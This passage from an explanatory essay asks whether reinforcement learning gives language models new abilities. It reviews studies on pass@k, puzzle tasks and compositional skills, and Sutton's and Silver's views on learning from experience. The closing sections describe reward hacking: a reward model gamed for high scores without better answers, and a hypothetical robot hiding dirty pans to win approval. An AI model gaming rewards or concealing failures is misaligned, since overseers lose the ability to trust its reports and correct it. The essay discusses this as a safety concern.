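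Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

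Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand what it could solve, as it had for DeepSeek.

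The gains from RL still matter, because someone who needs an answer usually can't check 128 candidates. For that person, a model that is right on the first attempt has an ability the base model lacks. But these results are evidence against the idea that the models were discovering new strategies the way AlphaZero did.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task where the base model had no existing ability for training to draw out. They wrote new puzzles for Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed every time, even with 128 attempts at each.

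Rewarding only programs that passed every test didn't improve the model, because no program passed them all. So Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test passed. Training with partial credit alone also stalled, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The model made little visible progress for about 450 more steps, then suddenly found a strategy that worked and ended up solving all 100 test puzzles.

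This is strong evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't otherwise solve in a realistic number of attempts. But the model could already program, and the prompt included an explanation of the new language. The researchers also had to design a reward that led the model towards the solution, and the same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles.

In a second experiment, they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, such as gravity and a moving box, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

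The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues examined models that mostly learned from ordinary problems and all-or-nothing rewards, while Sun and colleagues chose a problem where those rewards fail and then changed the rewards.

### Evidence from 2026

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how much pretraining a model needs before rewards are useful. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised first-attempt accuracy on primary-school maths problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage did not improve.

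RL applied directly to these copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning, not RL, causes the narrowing that earlier researchers reported. Fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in maths models trained without it. Their base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the RL-trained models, so a comparison that stops at 32 could miss this.

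On harder, competition-style problems, RL gave smaller gains. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining increased that gain. Well-chosen human writing therefore made the reward more effective, which weakens the case that the reward explains the ability.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, a study from May 2026, RL-trained models recalled the answers to trivia questions much more readily than their base models, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. *Beyond Reasoning* concludes that RL mainly makes knowledge the models already have easier to recall. This is unsurprising, since a model can't learn a fact from rewards if it never produces the correct answer.

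Several researchers have studied whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 41823 into 18234 and then 48234. Qu taught three small models both operations until they were nearly perfect at each, then asked them to apply two to four operations in sequence. Before RL, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each.

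Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences and trained every copy with the same RL procedure. The table shows first-attempt accuracy before and after RL.

| Model | No worked examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

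Improvement depended on whether a model sometimes got a whole problem right. Qu found that Gemma, which seems to be an exception in the first column, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began, and those rare successes were enough to start learning. Copies that had never practised the second operation by itself also improved once they had seen 300 mixed examples, even though they still failed at that operation alone.

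Other experiments support this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems if it had already seen worked chains of two, but taught it nothing if it had seen no chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone stayed below 3% on tasks that chained four text operations. Models that first learned from worked combinations started RL at 40–48% and reached 50–61%, with half as much training. All these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large models. The basic reason should still apply, because an algorithm that learns by comparing rewards needs some of them to differ.

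A language model that types at random will never prove a theorem, so it gets a reward of zero every time and has no better results to learn from. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because one side wins when a Go program plays against itself, which gives even a beginner both good and bad results to compare. "Reward is Enough" assumes that an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to gain more reward. For language models, pretraining often makes that assumption true. This doesn't refute the claim that reward is sufficient, but it means that the practical claim depends on pretraining as well as reward.

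### Where Silver and Sutton went next

Silver and Sutton, who wrote "Reward is Enough" with two colleagues, think that pretraining on human text is a detour. Their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". They credit language models for their generality but attribute it to human data. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the essay is an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*.

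Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and he argued that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say, so a model can't have prior knowledge of what is right. He also objected that a deployed model doesn't learn when something unexpected happens to it.

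Patel replied that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, and that developers can then train it on experience. The experiments with small models support him on this point. He also said that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same method shouldn't work elsewhere. Sutton answered that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof and compute the consequences of its assumptions, but that it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

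With that answer, Sutton concedes that a language model trained with rewards can have a goal. His remaining objection is to starting with human knowledge. He accepts that one can start there and add learning from experience later, but he says this has always turned out badly in the history of AI, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and lose to people with more scalable methods. He admits that he is speculating about the reason.

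Sutton also told Patel that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. That may be true for a squirrel, but most of the knowledge useful to a machine that has to do mathematics or run a company is knowledge people have already worked out.

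The alternative title on the McGill slides, "Interaction + Goals are enough", fits Sutton's recent position better than "Reward is Enough" does. The lecturer's name isn't on the slides, so it's unclear whether any of the paper's authors suggested the alternative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a reward, but its interaction with the world was only answering one question at a time and getting a score.

Both men have since started companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia reports in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He now says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more credit than he gave them when he spoke with Patel.

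Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. The company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say it plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything, from movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, describes agents that go beyond the limits of human data.

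This would be a much cleaner test of the practical claim than any language model, but the agent would again face the difficulty of getting its first reward. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a series of tasks that starts with easy ones. Such a series can work, but only with the right tasks. Sun and colleagues found that practice on puzzles about matching patterns prepared their model for the puzzles it had been failing, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about numbers didn't.

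### The choice of reward

Silver and colleagues suggested in 2021 that almost any reward, even one for collecting pebbles, might produce intelligence in a rich enough environment. For language models, the choice of reward has mattered a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became very good at problems with checkable answers, but Guo and colleagues report that it was limited at writing and open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' replies to general requests, it won 24.7% of comparisons. The finished R1, which also learned from human-written examples and from rewards for helpfulness, won 87.6%.

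A program can check a sum but can't check an essay, so for general requests Guo and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of two answers was better and used its score as the reward. They used this reward only in the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers. They say that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward.

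A defender of the pebble example can say that answering isolated questions is a limited environment, and that an agent living among people would need to write well to get almost anything. That may be true, but such an agent would also have more ways to get its reward dishonestly.

Some AI safety researchers think this is the main unsolved problem with learning from experience. Suppose the kitchen robot gets its reward when a person inspects the room and approves. Cleaning earns approval, but so does hiding the dirty pans in a cupboard. If the person finds the pans and gives the robot a lower reward, the robot may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide them better. Both lessons fit the rewards it has received, and hiding the pans better may earn it more reward. The more capable the robot becomes, the harder it is for the person to tell which lesson it has learned.

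Today's language models offer limited reassurance here, because they learn most of their behavior from human text and reinforcement learning only adjusts it. An agent with no pretraining or imitation would learn nearly all its behavior from its rewards.

The usual reply is that developers can correct cheating with rewards too, since if one reward can teach a model that the right answer is good, another can teach it that lying is bad. This should work for the lies that developers catch, but it may fail in situations they never tested. An agent that keeps learning has an advantage because a new situation becomes part of its training as soon as it acts in it. Somebody can mark the robot down for the hidden pans after opening the cupboard, but that kind of correction comes too late if the robot's first serious mistake can't be undone.
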